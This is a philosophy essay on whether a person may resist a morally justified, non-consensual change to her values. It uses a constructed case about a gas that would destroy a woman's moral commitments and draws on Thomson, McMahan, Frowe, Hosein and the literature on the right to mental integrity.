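# Resisting a justified interference with one's own mind

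## What is being asked, and the ways an interference can be justified

Value modification is changing what another person cares about or is committed to, without her consent and by means other than giving her reasons. Giving a believer a drug that dissolved her faith would count, but talking her out of it with an argument would not. People ordinarily have a right against such treatment, called the right to mental integrity, which protects their minds from significant interference without their consent. But few rights are absolute, and someone might act rightly in going against this one because much worse harm will otherwise come to other people or because a legitimate authority has ordered it. The question is whether the person whose values are about to change may then resist, and whether she may run, block the interference, deceive or injure to keep her values.

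If an interference with someone's mind were simply wrong, she could defend herself much as she could against an assault. If she had no right against it, she would have little to complain of. The harder case is an interference that is permissible, perhaps even required, but goes against a right she still has. It seems that she has to allow it, since it would be odd for morality to approve both of an act and of its prevention. Yet it is hard to see why she should submit while someone takes what is hers. Philosophers have argued about this almost entirely with cases in which the victim could be killed or seriously injured, and we shouldn't assume that their conclusions apply unchanged to interference with a mind.

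### Claims and liberties

The legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld distinguished several things called "rights", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Rights* calls his analysis by far the most widely followed account of the form that rights take. Two of his categories, claims and liberties, matter most for resistance. The encyclopedia's general entry on rights defines a claim this way: A has a claim that B do something if and only if B has a duty to A to do it. An employee's claim to her wages consists in her employer's duty to her to pay them. To have a liberty (Hohfeld's word was "privilege") to do something is to have no duty not to do it, as a licensed driver has no duty not to drive.

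The right to mental integrity is a claim, because it puts other people under a duty to its holder. Permission to resist is, in the first place, only a liberty, meaning that the victim has no duty to hold still. This liberty does not by itself give anyone a duty to let her succeed. Two people who spot the same banknote on an empty pavement are each at liberty to pick it up, and neither has a claim that the other hang back. Someone who confuses liberties with claims will think it contradictory that the engineer may act and the victim may stop him. There may be good objections to that idea, but the logic of permission alone does not rule it out.

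### The trolley, and the right that stays behind

The usual illustration began with Philippa Foot. In *The Trolley Problem*, Thomson (1985) worked out the version in which a bystander has to choose. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and the bystander can throw a switch to turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. Thomson assumed that the bystander may throw the switch. She also thought there was some reason to say that doing so would wrong the one person, who had never offered his life: "the bystander volunteered it for him".

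Thomson gave reasons to doubt the simpler view that, in these circumstances, the one person has no right that the trolley stay off his track. If nobody were on the main track and the bystander turned the trolley onto him for no purpose, that would plainly go against his right to life. If the arrival of five people in danger removes that right, then the presence of five patients who need organs should remove the right of a healthy young man who comes in for a check-up, yet hardly anybody believes that the surgeon may cut him up. It would also be circular to say that the man on the side track lacks the right because turning the trolley is permissible, if the missing right was supposed to explain why turning it is permissible. Thomson did not claim to have proved that he keeps the right. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) makes it part of the idea of a lesser-evil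 justification that the person harmed keeps his right, which is why a small net saving of life is not enough to justify harming him.

McMahan, in *Self-Defense Against Justified Threateners*, calls an act against a right an infringement if it is permissible, all things considered, and a violation if it is impermissible. (Thomson uses "infringement" for both and reserves "violation" for the impermissible ones.) An act that harms innocent people has a lesser-evil justification when it is the only way to avert a substantially greater harm to other, more numerous innocent people. How much greater the harm must be depends on the right. Gordon-Solmon and Pummer, in *Lesser-Evil Justifications* (2022), say the harm prevented must be great enough relative to the stringency of the right. They note that some people deny that turning the trolley is permissible, and cite a later paper by Thomson (2008)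 for the view that turning it would violate the one person's rights. For anyone who takes that view of every such case, the problem of justified interference does not arise, because the victim faces an ordinary wrong.

Harm can be justified in different ways. Rodin (2011), in *Justifying Harm*, compares two cases. In one, a man can save an innocent victim from a villain's attack only by killing the villain. In the other, a man rushing to catch an infant at the edge of a precipice knocks a bystander to the ground and bruises his ribs. Both men act justifiably. The villain suffers no wrong, and nobody owes him or his estate an apology, but the rescuer has infringed the bystander's right and owes him some apology or compensation. Harms to bystanders also add up, whereas the number of aggressors doesn't affect whether each is liable, so fifty villains attacking one victim would all be liable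 to be killed. Similarly, five patients who depended on the villain for surgery would not affect his liability, but if they depended on the bystander, their need would bear directly on whether the rescuer may knock him down.

The villain is liable to the harm, meaning that he has no right against it in the circumstances. Normally he also may not fight back, but McMahan allows a rare exception. In his example, a member of a terrorist group is about to commit a murder when he sees a police sniper taking aim at him. He is also the only person who can, and will, disarm a bomb that would otherwise kill hundreds tomorrow. He is liable to be shot and has no right of self-defence, but he may still have a lesser-evil justification for killing the sniper.

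### How strong a justification is

"Justified" also differs from "permissible" and "required". For McMahan, an act is permissible if it is not wrong, all things considered. It is justified if it is permissible and there is a positive moral reason to do it. Whistling on the way to work is permissible but usually not justified in this sense, because there is usually no moral reason to do it. An act is required if the moral reasons for it are decisive, so that not doing it would be wrong.

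Philosophers disagree about how to classify turning the trolley. Thomson thought the bystander may turn it but need not. Gordon-Solmon and Pummer defend the same position with illustrative numbers. In their example, turning the trolley is impermissible if it saves only one person. If it saves between three and eighteen, the reasons for saving them and the reasons against killing the one are roughly balanced, and the bystander may turn it or not. If it saves a hundred, he must turn it. The exact figures are unimportant, but the middle range matters for resistance, because if the rescuer was free not to turn the trolley, it is harder to explain how his victim could have a duty to let him turn it.

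### Defensive Trolley

In Defensive Trolley, which Helen Frowe adapted in 2018 from a case of Jonathan Quong's, the person on the side track can defend himself. The trolley is heading for the five, and a bystander, Engineer, is about to turn it towards Workman, who will die. Workman can throw a grenade that will destroy the switch and kill Engineer before the trolley turns, but then the trolley will hit the five. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many people have the intuition that Workman may throw the grenade even if Engineer has a lesser-evil justification for turning the trolley.

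McMahan calls someone in the position of Engineer in Defensive Trolley a justified threatener, meaning someone who acts with moral justification but will infringe the right of a person who is not liable to the harm. A just threatener, such as the man who shoots Rodin's villain, threatens only people who are liable to the harm or deserve it. In Defensive Trolley, the victim's grenade both kills Engineer and thwarts the rescue. A victim with different equipment might thwart the rescue without hurting anybody.

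### Mara and the gas

The following constructed case is modelled on Defensive Trolley, but the threat is to a person's mind instead of her life. Five people in a town will die unless an engineer releases a gas at a fixed hour. The gas will permanently destroy the deepest moral commitments of one resident, Mara, and will harm no one else. She has not consented, did nothing to bring the danger about, and would have had no duty to give up those commitments voluntarily to save the five. Everyone involved knows all of this. Before the hour comes, Mara can jam the valve, lie to the engineer that the gas has already been released, or injure him so that he cannot open the valve. Each of these would save her commitments and let the five die.

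The engineer's lesser-evil justification is stipulated, and a reader of Thomson might question it. She discusses a case of Foot's in which a hospital can save five patients by manufacturing a gas, but only by releasing lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient who cannot be moved. She thought the hospital plainly may not do this. The bystander in the trolley case makes an existing threat endanger fewer people, whereas the fumes are a new threat. Mara's gas is also a new threat, but it does not kill her, so the exchange is not one life for five (although how far short of death her loss falls is an open question). The objection to new threats may also not hold when enough people would be saved. McMahan suspects that it doesn't, and in his own central example bombers cause an explosion that will kill five neutral villagers as a side effect of saving a hundred civilians. For anyone still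 doubtful, the case can be changed so that the gas is already leaking towards the five, whom it would kill, and the engineer diverts it down Mara's street. Thomson thought it permissible to deflect fumes from a room of five into a room of one.

Four variants alter one thing at a time.

- (a) Means. There is no gas. A pill would make Mara gladly give ten years of work that saves the five, which is more than she owes them.
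- (b) Authority. A lawful body orders the release after a fair hearing.
- (c) Liability. Mara culpably caused the danger, and changing her is the least harmful way to stop her.
- (d) Avoidable. Mara can leave town before the hour at no cost to the five.

The pill in (a) differs from the gas because the rescuer needs Mara. If she had moved away years ago, the gas would still save the five, but the pill would save nobody. Thomson doubted that this test marks a deep moral difference. Gordon-Solmon and Pummer, however, hold that a right against being killed as a means is more stringent than a right against being killed as a side effect. They suggest that it might take a hundred lives to override the first right where three would override the second. If their claim about killing carries over to interference with minds, saving five lives might justify the gas but not the pill. It also matters that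 ten years of work is more than Mara owes. If she already had a duty to do the work, giving her the pill would be closer to enforcing a debt.

In (d) the engineer may still open the valve, but changing Mara is no longer justified, because a lesser-evil justification requires that there be no other way to avoid the greater evil. If she leaves, she escapes the change without thwarting anything, and anyone who locked her in would violate her right.

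### What "justified" means in each case

Someone could call the interference justified in the main case, in (b) and in (c), and would be saying something different each time.

In the main case, the interference is justified because the five lives outweigh Mara's claim, and any passer-by at the valve could give the same reason. If few enough lives were at stake, the interference would no longer be justified. Mara keeps her claim even when it is outweighed, as Thomson's one person does, and she is owed something afterwards. Rodin's bystander will go on feeling his injured ribs, but Mara, once changed, may see nothing to be sorry about and may even thank the engineer. Her later gratitude cannot settle whether somebody infringed her right, because that depends on what she was entitled to before the valve opened.

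In (b) the justification depends on who made the decision and how. The lawful body presumably had the five in mind, but its order is supposed to add a reason beyond saving their lives. That reason would affect Mara's liberty to resist, but it would not by itself cancel her claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions homeowners whose houses are demolished to make way for a new road. They are entitled to compensation, but it does not follow that they may stop the demolition by force. Mara might similarly keep a claim against the loss while acquiring a duty not to obstruct it. Some philosophers use "liability" more broadly. For Victor Tadros, a taxpayer is liable to pay her taxes because she has a duty to bear that cost, whether or not she has forfeited anything. But an order and a fair hearing are not enough, without further argument, to establish that Mara has a duty of that kind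 to give up her deepest commitments.

Variant (c) is the only one in which Mara no longer has a right that the change would infringe. In *Moral Liability to 'Crime-Preventing Neurointervention'*, McMahan argues that people can be liable to mental alteration just as they can be liable to a bullet in the leg. Suppose a man is setting off to rape a child, and the only way to stop him is to slip a drug into his drink that suppresses his sexual desire for a year. On McMahan's account, he is liable to this alteration even though he does not consent to it. This liability comes from responsibility, so if a test could infallibly identify a small boy as a future offender, any justification for restraining him in advance would have to be of another kind, such as a lesser-evil one, and would face different limits. McMahan calls his conclusions provisional, but his argument is the clearest support for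 extending the idea of liability from bodies to minds. It does not fully cover Mara's case, because a person is liable only to harm that is necessary and proportionate, and permanently losing one's moral commitments is a greater harm than losing sexual desire for a year. Variant (c) addresses this difference by stipulating that nothing milder would stop her and that she threatens five people's lives.

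### The answers on offer

Philosophers have given four main answers to Defensive Trolley.

- Uwe Steinhoff and others hold that a justified threatener is liable to defensive harm, so that Workman may kill Engineer even though the five then die.
- Quong, in *Agent-Relative Prerogatives to Do Harm* (2016), denies that liability is needed: a person may sometimes harm someone who is not liable, as an unrelated third party may not, and Workman may therefore kill Engineer, at least where this does not prevent the rescue of the five.
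- McMahan thinks that Workman may not kill Engineer but may jam the switch harmlessly to save his own life, unless the number of people who would die as a result is too large.
- Frowe holds that Workman may do neither.

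## What a person loses when her values are changed

How much Mara stands to lose affects how many lives it takes to justify the gas and how far she may go to stop it. Almost any good purpose could justify a trivial interference with her mind. If losing her commitments were nearly as bad as dying, saving five lives might not be enough. By stipulation, five are enough in this case. Whether that stipulation is reasonable depends partly on the right and partly on what the gas would destroy.

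### What the right covers

Most defenders of a right to mental integrity start from the better-established right over one's body. Douglas and Forsberg (2021), in *Three Rationales for a Legal Right to Mental Integrity*, compare two cases. In one, a barista thinks a customer looks low and slips a mild antidepressant into his coffee, which lifts his mood for a few hours. In the other, he looks wheezy and she slips in an asthma drug. The two drugs affect his body about equally, but the antidepressant seems the more serious wrong, or at least a different one, and a separate duty not to interfere with minds would explain why. Such a duty would also explain why it is wrong to hypnotise someone against his will, which hardly affects his body.

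Douglas and Forsberg next argue that the usual grounds for a right over one's body apply at least as well to the mind. If people own themselves, they presumably own their minds, and if the right protects an interest in running one's own life, hypnosis threatens that interest as much as a needle does. Finally, they appeal to technology. A housemate could dull the pain in a sleeper's leg by holding magnets just above his scalp, and a law against touching would not easily cover what she did. However, they say they are not at all convinced that the three rationales justify a legal right.

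Mara's case shows why it matters whether the right over one's mind is separate from the right over one's body. She will breathe the gas in, so it interferes with her body too, but only slightly. If she had only a right over her body, one life would easily outweigh it.

Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby and Peter Ubel object that a right to mental integrity is superfluous, because more familiar rights already explain the wrongs in question. They also think it would demand too much, since people influence one another's minds all the time. In reply, Aas uses these objections to work out what the right would have to involve. The magnets are a fair answer to the first objection. Whether the right demands too much depends on which influences count as interference, and the accounts differ on that.

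The legal scholars Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel, whose 2014 article "Crimes Against Minds" Douglas and Forsberg call seminal, proposed a broad right to mental self-determination. It would protect people from manipulation and from severe interference by the state or anyone else. Their examples include a restaurant that spikes drinks with an appetite stimulant and an online shop that uses subliminal images. Bublitz argues in *Why Means Matter* that the law should also distinguish direct interventions, which act on the brain biologically, from indirect ones, which work through stimuli a person perceives. Mendlow (2018), in a *Yale Law Journal* essay on why the state may not punish mere thoughts, understands mental integrity more narrowly, as freedom from direct and forcible manipulation of the mind.

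In *Protecting Minds*, Douglas (2026) holds that the right protects people against actions that significantly alter their mental states through processes insensitive to the reasons for or against the change. Drugging someone is the obvious example, but subliminal images also count, as do loot boxes, the randomised rewards that keep people playing computer games. *The Right to Mental Autonomy* draws a similar boundary, because it analyses the right as one to form attitudes in light of reasons.

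The gas is a clear interference on Douglas's account, since it would dissolve Mara's commitments whether or not she had good reason to hold them. It is less clearly "manipulation", because the engineer isn't trying to steer Mara and would be happy if the gas did nothing to her. If the right protected only against people who set out to control a mind, the pill in variant (a) would infringe it and the gas might not. That would be strange, because someone who knowingly crushes a bystander's leg infringes a right over the body even without aiming at the leg, and there is no evident reason to protect minds less.

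Several legal texts recognize a right to mental integrity, but none specifies how much weight it carries. Article 3(1) of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone the right to respect for his or her physical and mental integrity, and Article 17 of the UN disability convention gives persons with disabilities the same right on an equal basis with others. The European Court of Human Rights has interpreted the right to private life as protecting psychological integrity, but states may limit that right for good enough reasons. Freedom of thought, however, is absolute in international human rights law, as Alegre points out in *The United Nations Has Sounded the Alarm on Mind-Reading Tech*, although its interpretation is underdeveloped. If it covered Mara's commitments, a state could not legally release the gas, no matter how many lives were at stake.

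The newest instrument is the Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which UNESCO's member states adopted in November 2025. One of its aims, according to UN News (2025), is that people keep control over their mind and body, but it is non-binding, so it does not change the scope of the treaty rights. A proposal recorded by the UN Human Rights Council would bar the use of neural data to alter a person's ideas, but it remains a proposal. According to the *Guiding principles for states on human rights*, the permissible limits of the right to mental integrity still need clarifying.

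### What the gas would take from Mara

Mara would lose some control over her own judgement. If a friend tried to argue her out of her commitments, she could answer him, check what he said or walk away, but the gas gives her no argument to answer. She would still reason as well afterwards as before. Douglas and Forsberg describe autonomy as including both control over one's own life and freedom from the control of others. The gas overrides Mara's control of her life once, with lasting effects, but it doesn't put her under anybody else's control.

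She would also lose what she had built on those commitments. Bernard Williams used "integrity" to mean a person's attachment to the projects and attitudes she takes most seriously. In his 1973 critique of utilitarianism, he objected to a morality that would require someone to set such projects aside whenever other people's welfare outweighed them. He later called some of them ground projects, because they give a person her reason for going on living. Suppose Mara has spent twenty years running a refuge because she believes nobody should turn a stranger away. After the gas, she can still do the accounts and remember the residents' names, but she no longer sees why the refuge should matter to her. Her friendships with the other volunteers, and perhaps her marriage, rested on the same belief.

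Williams was writing about what morality can require a person to do. The engineer isn't asking Mara to do anything, so Williams's argument does not show that he must leave her alone, but it does help explain how much she loses. Douglas (2026), in a post titled *Thomas Douglas's "Protecting Minds"*, suggests that the wrongness of an interference may depend on how important the altered mental states are. A state can be important because many others depend on it or because the person identifies with it, and Mara's commitments are important in both ways. Douglas is unsure whether to count knock-on effects as well, such as a passion for model trains that develops after somebody secretly lifts your mood. Losing the refuge and the marriage adds to the wrong done to Mara if such effects count, and is still a loss if they don't.

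A third possible loss is continuity with her later self. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that what matters in survival is psychological connections, such as memories, intentions and lasting traits of character, which hold to different degrees. He described a young Russian nobleman who will inherit land and means to give it to the peasants. Fearing that his ideals will fade, the nobleman signs a document giving the land away, which only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise not to revoke it even if he later asks her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think that he no longer exists. In middle age he asks her to revoke the document. Parfit thought that the wife could plausibly believe she had made the promise to the young man and that the older man cannot release her from it.

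The nobleman's way of talking overstates Mara's loss. She would keep her memories, her skills, her sense of humour and most of her affections, so most of the connections would survive. McMahan's *The Ethics of Killing* (2002) offers a way to measure the difference. On his account, a person has a "time-relative interest" in a future good, whose strength depends on how good it would be and how closely she is tied now to the self who would enjoy it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose Mara has forty good years ahead of her, each worth one unit, and ordinary ties to her later self would make each count at 0.8, for a total of 32. If the gas weakens the ties so that each year counts at 0.6, the total falls to 24. Death would reduce it to zero, so her loss from the gas would be a quarter of her loss from death.

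That fraction depends entirely on the figures, and the calculation includes only her interest in future goods, so it leaves out the refuge, which she cares about for the residents' sake. Still, the gas would be nearly as bad for her as death only if it caused a very large drop in connectedness, and a change in moral commitments alone is unlikely to do that.

Finally, Mara might lose her standing to object, or at least any wish to use it. This would make the change harder to put right than an injury. Suppose a second gas could restore her old commitments a year later, but the changed Mara doesn't want them back. Releasing it without her consent would infringe the right to mental integrity again, because the mind it altered would now be hers. So the most direct remedy is unavailable unless she comes to regret the change. Money might make up for some of the consequences, but she would no longer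 value most of what she had lost. Prevention therefore matters more for Mara than for the owner of a damaged house.

### If she is glad afterwards

Perhaps nothing went wrong, since she is glad her values were changed. Her life may be easier, and it seems odd to insist on a complaint that nobody wants to make.

John Rawls considered a similar case in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Two people in full possession of their reason hold different religious or philosophical beliefs, and some psychological process could convert each to the other's view. Both would eventually accept their new beliefs sincerely. Rawls said we still may not impose the process on them. He allowed later acceptance to help justify paternalism only where a person's reason and will have failed or not yet developed. A delirious patient who recovers and thanks the doctors for restraining him judges with powers his illness had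 taken away. Mara's powers of judgement are intact before the gas, and the gas does not improve them.

Letting a person's gladness cancel her complaint is also a problem when the interference itself caused the gladness. On that view, a drug that removed her commitments and left her miserable would wrong her, but a stronger drug that also made her grateful would not, so someone could reduce his blame by altering her more thoroughly.

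Later gladness can still be evidence under this argument. The changed Mara might notice, correctly, that her old commitments made her harsh to her children, and that would be a reason to think those commitments were worse than she had believed. But people can also reasonably be glad of a mistake. Elizabeth Harman made this point in a 2009 article on what she called "I'll be glad I did it" reasoning. Parents who decline to cure their baby's deafness may be right to predict that the child will grow up glad of it, because people become attached to the lives they have. It doesn't follow that the parents should decline the cure.

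Mara's gladness about the change can reduce the harm, since she is better off content than bereft and needs less compensation. But she still has a claim, though the person most likely to complain no longer will. Other people could complain on her behalf, much as relatives may object when someone breaks a promise made to a person who has died.

The earlier Mara's view shouldn't decide everything, though. Her horror at the change comes from the commitments she would lose, and her later gratitude comes from no longer having them, so neither reaction is a neutral measure of how bad the change is. The earlier Mara does have priority on the narrower question of whether anyone may change her now, because it is her mind at the time and she has refused.

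### Reasons to give the loss less weight

Mara survives the gas. She will have a future, with values of her own, and may live it well. If harm is a loss of happiness, the gas may not harm her at all. But few people would apply that view to themselves. Most parents would not want a painless drug that ended their love for their children, even if it left them just as cheerful.

People's values also often change without anyone being wronged. People lose their faith after a bereavement, grow conservative or radical with age, and change greatly after having children. This shows that people have no general right to keep their values, but not that others may remove them, just as the frequency of natural death doesn't permit killing. Often the person also chose what changed her. Farbod Akhlaghi has claimed that people have a right to "revelatory autonomy" in transformative choices, roughly a right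 to find out for themselves who they will become, and Duarte d'Almeida and MacDonald examine that claim in *Is There a Right to Revelatory Autonomy?* Even without such a right, becoming a different person by having a child differs from becoming one because someone else interfered with your mind.

Ordinary change helps show how large the loss is. If Mara's commitments faded over twenty years, her friends might be sad, but they wouldn't mourn her as dead. The gas would produce the same final state much faster. This is worse partly because it is sudden, so she gets no chance to hand over the refuge or explain herself to her husband, and partly because somebody did it to her. Only what remains after setting those aside is the loss of the commitments themselves, and that loss is probably smaller than the case makes it feel.

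Some values are not worth keeping, but the right to mental integrity protects more than admirable states of mind, as does the ban on punishing thoughts. If the gas removed a bigot's contempt for his neighbours, he might well be better off, and his neighbours certainly would be. Still, neither of Douglas's grounds for calling a mental state important requires it to be good. The bigot's contempt may colour everything he thinks, and he may be proud of it. The sensible conclusion is that losing worthless values does a person less harm, but he still has a claim against the interference. An outsider should also be slow to decide that another person's values are worthless, since almost everyone who has wanted to reform other people's minds has believed this about their values. Mara's commitments are decent, so her claim depends little on this reply.

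In *Neuroethics* (2007), Neil Levy holds that people think partly with things outside their skulls, such as notebooks and familiar surroundings. Under the weaker version of the parity principle he proposes, altering someone's environment is as problematic as altering her brain to the extent that the reasons against altering her brain also apply to altering her environment. Employers, advertisers and city planners constantly alter people's surroundings, and most of these changes seem tolerable, so perhaps direct changes to the brain should seem tolerable too.

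The parity principle also works in the other direction. If the reasons against gassing Mara also apply to raising a child in a sect that allows no outside books, the sect may be worse than people think. Bublitz would add that people usually have some control over how they take in what they perceive, but none over a chemical acting on the brain. Douglas can accept much of Levy's point, because his test concerns sensitivity to reasons and does not depend on whether the cause is inside or outside the skull. Douglas and Forsberg think it possible that even a cafeteria that puts salad at eye level infringes a broad right to mental integrity. A right that covers such mild interference can't be very stringent in every instance. The natural answer is that its stringency varies with how much the interference changes and how important the change is. The right would then be near its most stringent when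 someone would permanently lose her deepest moral commitments.

### Changing her to obtain her work

In variant (a) the rescuer gives Mara a pill so that she will gladly do ten years of work that saves the five. Warren Quinn's 1989 article on the doctrine of double effect has a useful vocabulary for comparing this with the gas. Someone acts opportunistically if he involves the victim in his plan because her presence is useful to him. He acts eliminatively if he involves her in order to remove an obstacle or threat that she presents. Quinn thought opportunistic harm the harder of the two to justify. The pill is opportunistic. The gas is neither, because the engineer has no use for Mara and she is not in his way. (Stopping her from carrying out a threat, as in variant (c), would be eliminative.)

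A defender of the pill can point out that Mara will not feel used. Kant objected to a lying promise because its victim cannot share the deceiver's end, but once the pill has worked, Mara shares the rescuer's end completely. Nobody forces her to work, and she might be insulted at being called a tool. The pill looks considerate compared with ten years of forced labour.

Giving Mara the pill is kinder than forcing her to work, but it uses her no less. A forced labourer loses her time and effort but keeps her own opinion of the arrangement. The pill takes Mara's time and effort and also changes her opinion, because that opinion was preventing the rescuer from getting her work. She comes to share his end only because he needed her to. If that met Kant's test, he could use anyone he first made willing. As with the endorsement puzzle, agreement that an interference creates can't authorise that interference.

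So the pill needs a stronger justification than the gas, if using someone matters morally at all. Some philosophers, Thomson among them, doubt that it does. T. M. Scanlon argued in *Moral Dimensions* (2008) that an agent's intentions do not usually bear directly on whether his act is permissible. But one can object to the pill without appealing to the rescuer's intentions. The pill lets him benefit from ten years of Mara's life, which were not his to use, whereas the gas gives him nothing of hers. It is hard to say how much stronger the justification must be. Gordon-Solmon and Pummer's figures for killing, three lives against a hundred, imply a ratio of about one to thirty-three. If two lives were enough to justify the gas, the same ratio would require about sixty-seven for the pill. Nobody has argued that this ratio applies to interference with minds, and since Mara keeps most of her life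 in both cases, the right ratio may well be smaller.

### Beside death, injury and confinement

Death is worse for Mara than the gas. It would end everything, including her projects, cut every connection with her future, and leave her unable to form new attachments. Some people would rather die than betray what they believe, and she might be one of them. But martyrs usually die to avoid acting against beliefs they still hold, whereas the gas would remove Mara's beliefs. A sincere preference for death would give others a reason to take the loss of her values very seriously, but it would not show that the loss is as bad as death. This supports the stipulation about the engineer. If five lives can outweigh one in the trolley case, they can outweigh something less than a life here, leaving aside the worry about introducing a new threat.

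Injuries that heal and brief confinement rank well below the gas. A broken arm hurts and a week in a cell is frightening, but afterwards Mara would go back to the refuge. She could also say exactly what someone had done to her and demand redress.

A change of values is hardest to compare with permanent disability and long imprisonment. A person who loses a leg keeps her values but finds many of her projects harder to pursue, while a person who loses her commitments is still able to pursue her old projects but no longer has them. Many people would probably give up a leg to keep what they care about most, although a choice made in advance favours the values they hold when choosing. Ten years in prison would take a large part of Mara's life and could destroy the refuge and the marriage as surely as the gas. She would still have her own view of her imprisonment, and she might come out with her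 commitments intact. But prison changes people too, often for the worse, and few of those who find mind-altering treatment unthinkable object as strongly to long sentences. Douglas argued in a 2014 article on criminal rehabilitation that it is not obvious why the right against bodily interference should be more robust than the right to free movement, and the same question arises about a right against interference with the mind.

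It is reasonable to consider the permanent destruction of someone's deepest commitments less bad than death and about as bad as the loss of a limb or many years of confinement. Temporary or shallow changes are much less bad, and some are less bad than a broken arm. Someone who measures harm only by how good a life feels to the person living it will consider the gas less harmful than this ranking implies, while someone who takes Parfit's nobleman at his word will consider it almost as bad as death.

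## Whether someone who interferes justifiably may be harmed in defence

If a mugger were about to cause Mara an injury as bad as losing a leg, she would be allowed to hurt him badly to prevent it. The engineer threatens her with a loss about that bad, but he has a good reason for what he is doing. Philosophers disagree about whether a reason that justifies what he does to her also preserves his right that she not hurt him. If he has lost that right, he is liable to be harmed in her defence.

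### Tactical Bombers

McMahan considers the question using a case he calls Tactical Bombers. Five airmen, who make all their decisions unanimously, are fighting in a just war of humanitarian intervention. Bombing a military target is the only way to save any of 100 civilians whom the enemy state's soldiers would otherwise kill, and it will save them all. The target is on the border with a neutral country, and the explosion will throw heavy debris onto a tiny village on the other side, killing its five inhabitants. The bombing will save twenty people for each person it kills, compared with five for each person killed in the trolley case.

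Further stipulations exclude other considerations. The civilians are strangers to the airmen, and the villagers have no special ties to one another, so nobody is defending a spouse or a child. The bomb will not kill enemy soldiers or otherwise hinder the enemy's war effort. Everyone involved knows the facts. The villagers would have no duty to bring about their own deaths to save the 100, just as Mara would have no duty to give up her commitments for the five. The villagers have an anti-aircraft weapon. If they fire it before the bomb drops, they will live, but the airmen and the 100 civilians will die.

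The villagers can't justify firing by claiming that the airmen deserve to die, since the airmen act justifiably and don't intend the villagers' deaths. The airmen haven't consented to being shot at either. Nor is firing the lesser evil, because it would kill as many people as it saved and the 100 would die as well. Firing could therefore be justified only if the airmen are liable to be killed, or if the villagers have a permission, which strangers lack, to put their own lives first.

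Most people with whom McMahan has discussed the case think the villagers may shoot. He compares it to the Winter War between the Soviet Union and Finland. The Soviet Union wanted a piece of Finnish territory to help it defend Leningrad and offered a larger piece of its own in exchange. When Finland refused, the Soviet Union went to war to take the land. The danger to Leningrad was real, since more than a million civilians later died in the German siege of the city. McMahan asks us to suppose that the Soviets had a lesser-evil justification and that the Finns were nonetheless permitted to refuse. Almost everyone outside the Soviet Union thought the Finns were right to fight. But few of Finland's admirers can have believed that the invasion was justified, so their admiration is weak evidence about whether people may resist a justified act. McMahan defended the view that the villagers may shoot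 in 2005. He has since come to distrust it, though he doesn't claim to have a decisive argument against it.

### Thomson's theory of defence

McMahan thinks Thomson's theory of self-defence, from her article *Self-Defense* (1991), has perhaps been the most influential. She begins with three cases. In the first, a man who hates you is driving a truck at you. In the second, the driver is blameless because a villain has injected him with a drug that made him temporarily insane. In the third, a villain has pushed a fat man off a cliff, and the man will crush you unless you shift your awning, which will deflect him to his death. Thomson thinks you may save yourself in all three cases, even though the drugged driver is not at fault and the falling man isn't doing anything. Her explanation has four steps.

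1. You have a right that he not kill you.
2. If he kills you, he will violate that right.
3. If you do not kill him, he will kill you.
4. Therefore, he has no right that you not kill him.

If the argument works, it also explains why the man who hates you may not fight back. He no longer has a right that you not kill him, so he can't justify fighting back by saying that you were about to. The argument also explains why a stranger with a gun may step in to save you. Thomson thinks the victim's permission, the attacker's lack of one and the stranger's permission all have the same source. The theory limits force too, because some rights are more stringent than others, so you may not kill even a villain to keep your hat.

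McMahan points out that Thomson's theory is about violations and that she does not discuss defence against permissible infringements. But she seems to offer a complete account of self-defence, and it gives no ground for calling the airmen liable, so he thinks it seems to imply that they are not.

Thomson's text supports this reading. To get from the first step to the second for the drugged driver, she asks whether morality might still permit him to kill you, and answers that he has only an excuse. Because the airmen have more than an excuse, in her terms they infringe the villagers' right without violating it. The second step is therefore false of them, and the argument does not go through for them. She also says that she will ignore the possibility of overridden rights, and she sets aside the question of how war affects self-defence as too hard.

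Thomson's other work does not clearly fill the gap. In *The Trolley Problem*, she suggests that the bystander wrongs the man on the side track, but she does not ask whether the man may stop the bystander. Her book *The Realm of Rights* has a chapter on self-defence, but in 1991 she wrote that she had been mistaken about some of the cases in it.

Thomson later changed her mind about the trolley case itself. Shaver (2011) reports in *Thomson's Trolley Switch* that she argued in "Turning the Trolley" (2008) that the bystander may not turn the trolley onto the one person. A textbook summary from Oxford University Press outlines her argument. Suppose the bystander can also turn the trolley onto himself. That would be admirable, but morality doesn't require it. If he turns it onto the other person instead, he makes someone else die for his good deed, which is unacceptable. And if that is unacceptable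 when he could sacrifice himself, it should also be unacceptable when he can't.

Together with the 1991 theory, this would seem to let the man on the side track kill the bystander to save himself. That inference combines two separate works and depends on the bystander being a wrongdoer, so it doesn't help with an interference that really is justified.

### From violations to infringements

One can extend Thomson's theory by changing the second step, so that a person becomes liable when he is going to violate or infringe a right. Adam Hosein proposed this in a 2014 chapter, which Kimberly Ferzan reviewed for Jotwell, an online journal in which legal scholars recommend recent work. Steinhoff is on the same side, and so are Kai Draper and Rodin. (Draper would not say that an attacker forfeits anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks the attacker never had a right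 against defensive harm in those circumstances.)

The extension is attractive because the villagers keep their right not to be killed. Like Thomson's drivers, the airmen are about to kill people who have that right, and a good reason for dropping the bomb does not make the debris any less deadly.

Yet Hosein does not accept the popular answer to Tactical Bombers. On Ferzan's account of his view, the villagers may not shoot the plane down before the bomb drops, because that would stop a justified act. The reason they may not stop it is the importance of saving the 100, not the airmen's own rights. If the villagers had a shield that would deflect the debris into the plane after the bomb had fallen, Hosein thinks they could use it, even though it would kill the crew, because the 100 would still be saved.

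He supports this with what he calls the principle of just beneficence. By this principle, someone who intervenes to redistribute harm must do so in the way that best satisfies justice, and people should bear the burdens of their own good deeds instead of shifting them onto others. Thomson's argument about the third track rests on a very similar thought. Ferzan wonders whether the principle instead shows that a rescuer who could have caused less evil was perhaps not justified in the first place. She may be right about a rescuer who had a better option, but her point doesn't apply to the airmen, who could save the 100 only by sending the debris onto the village.

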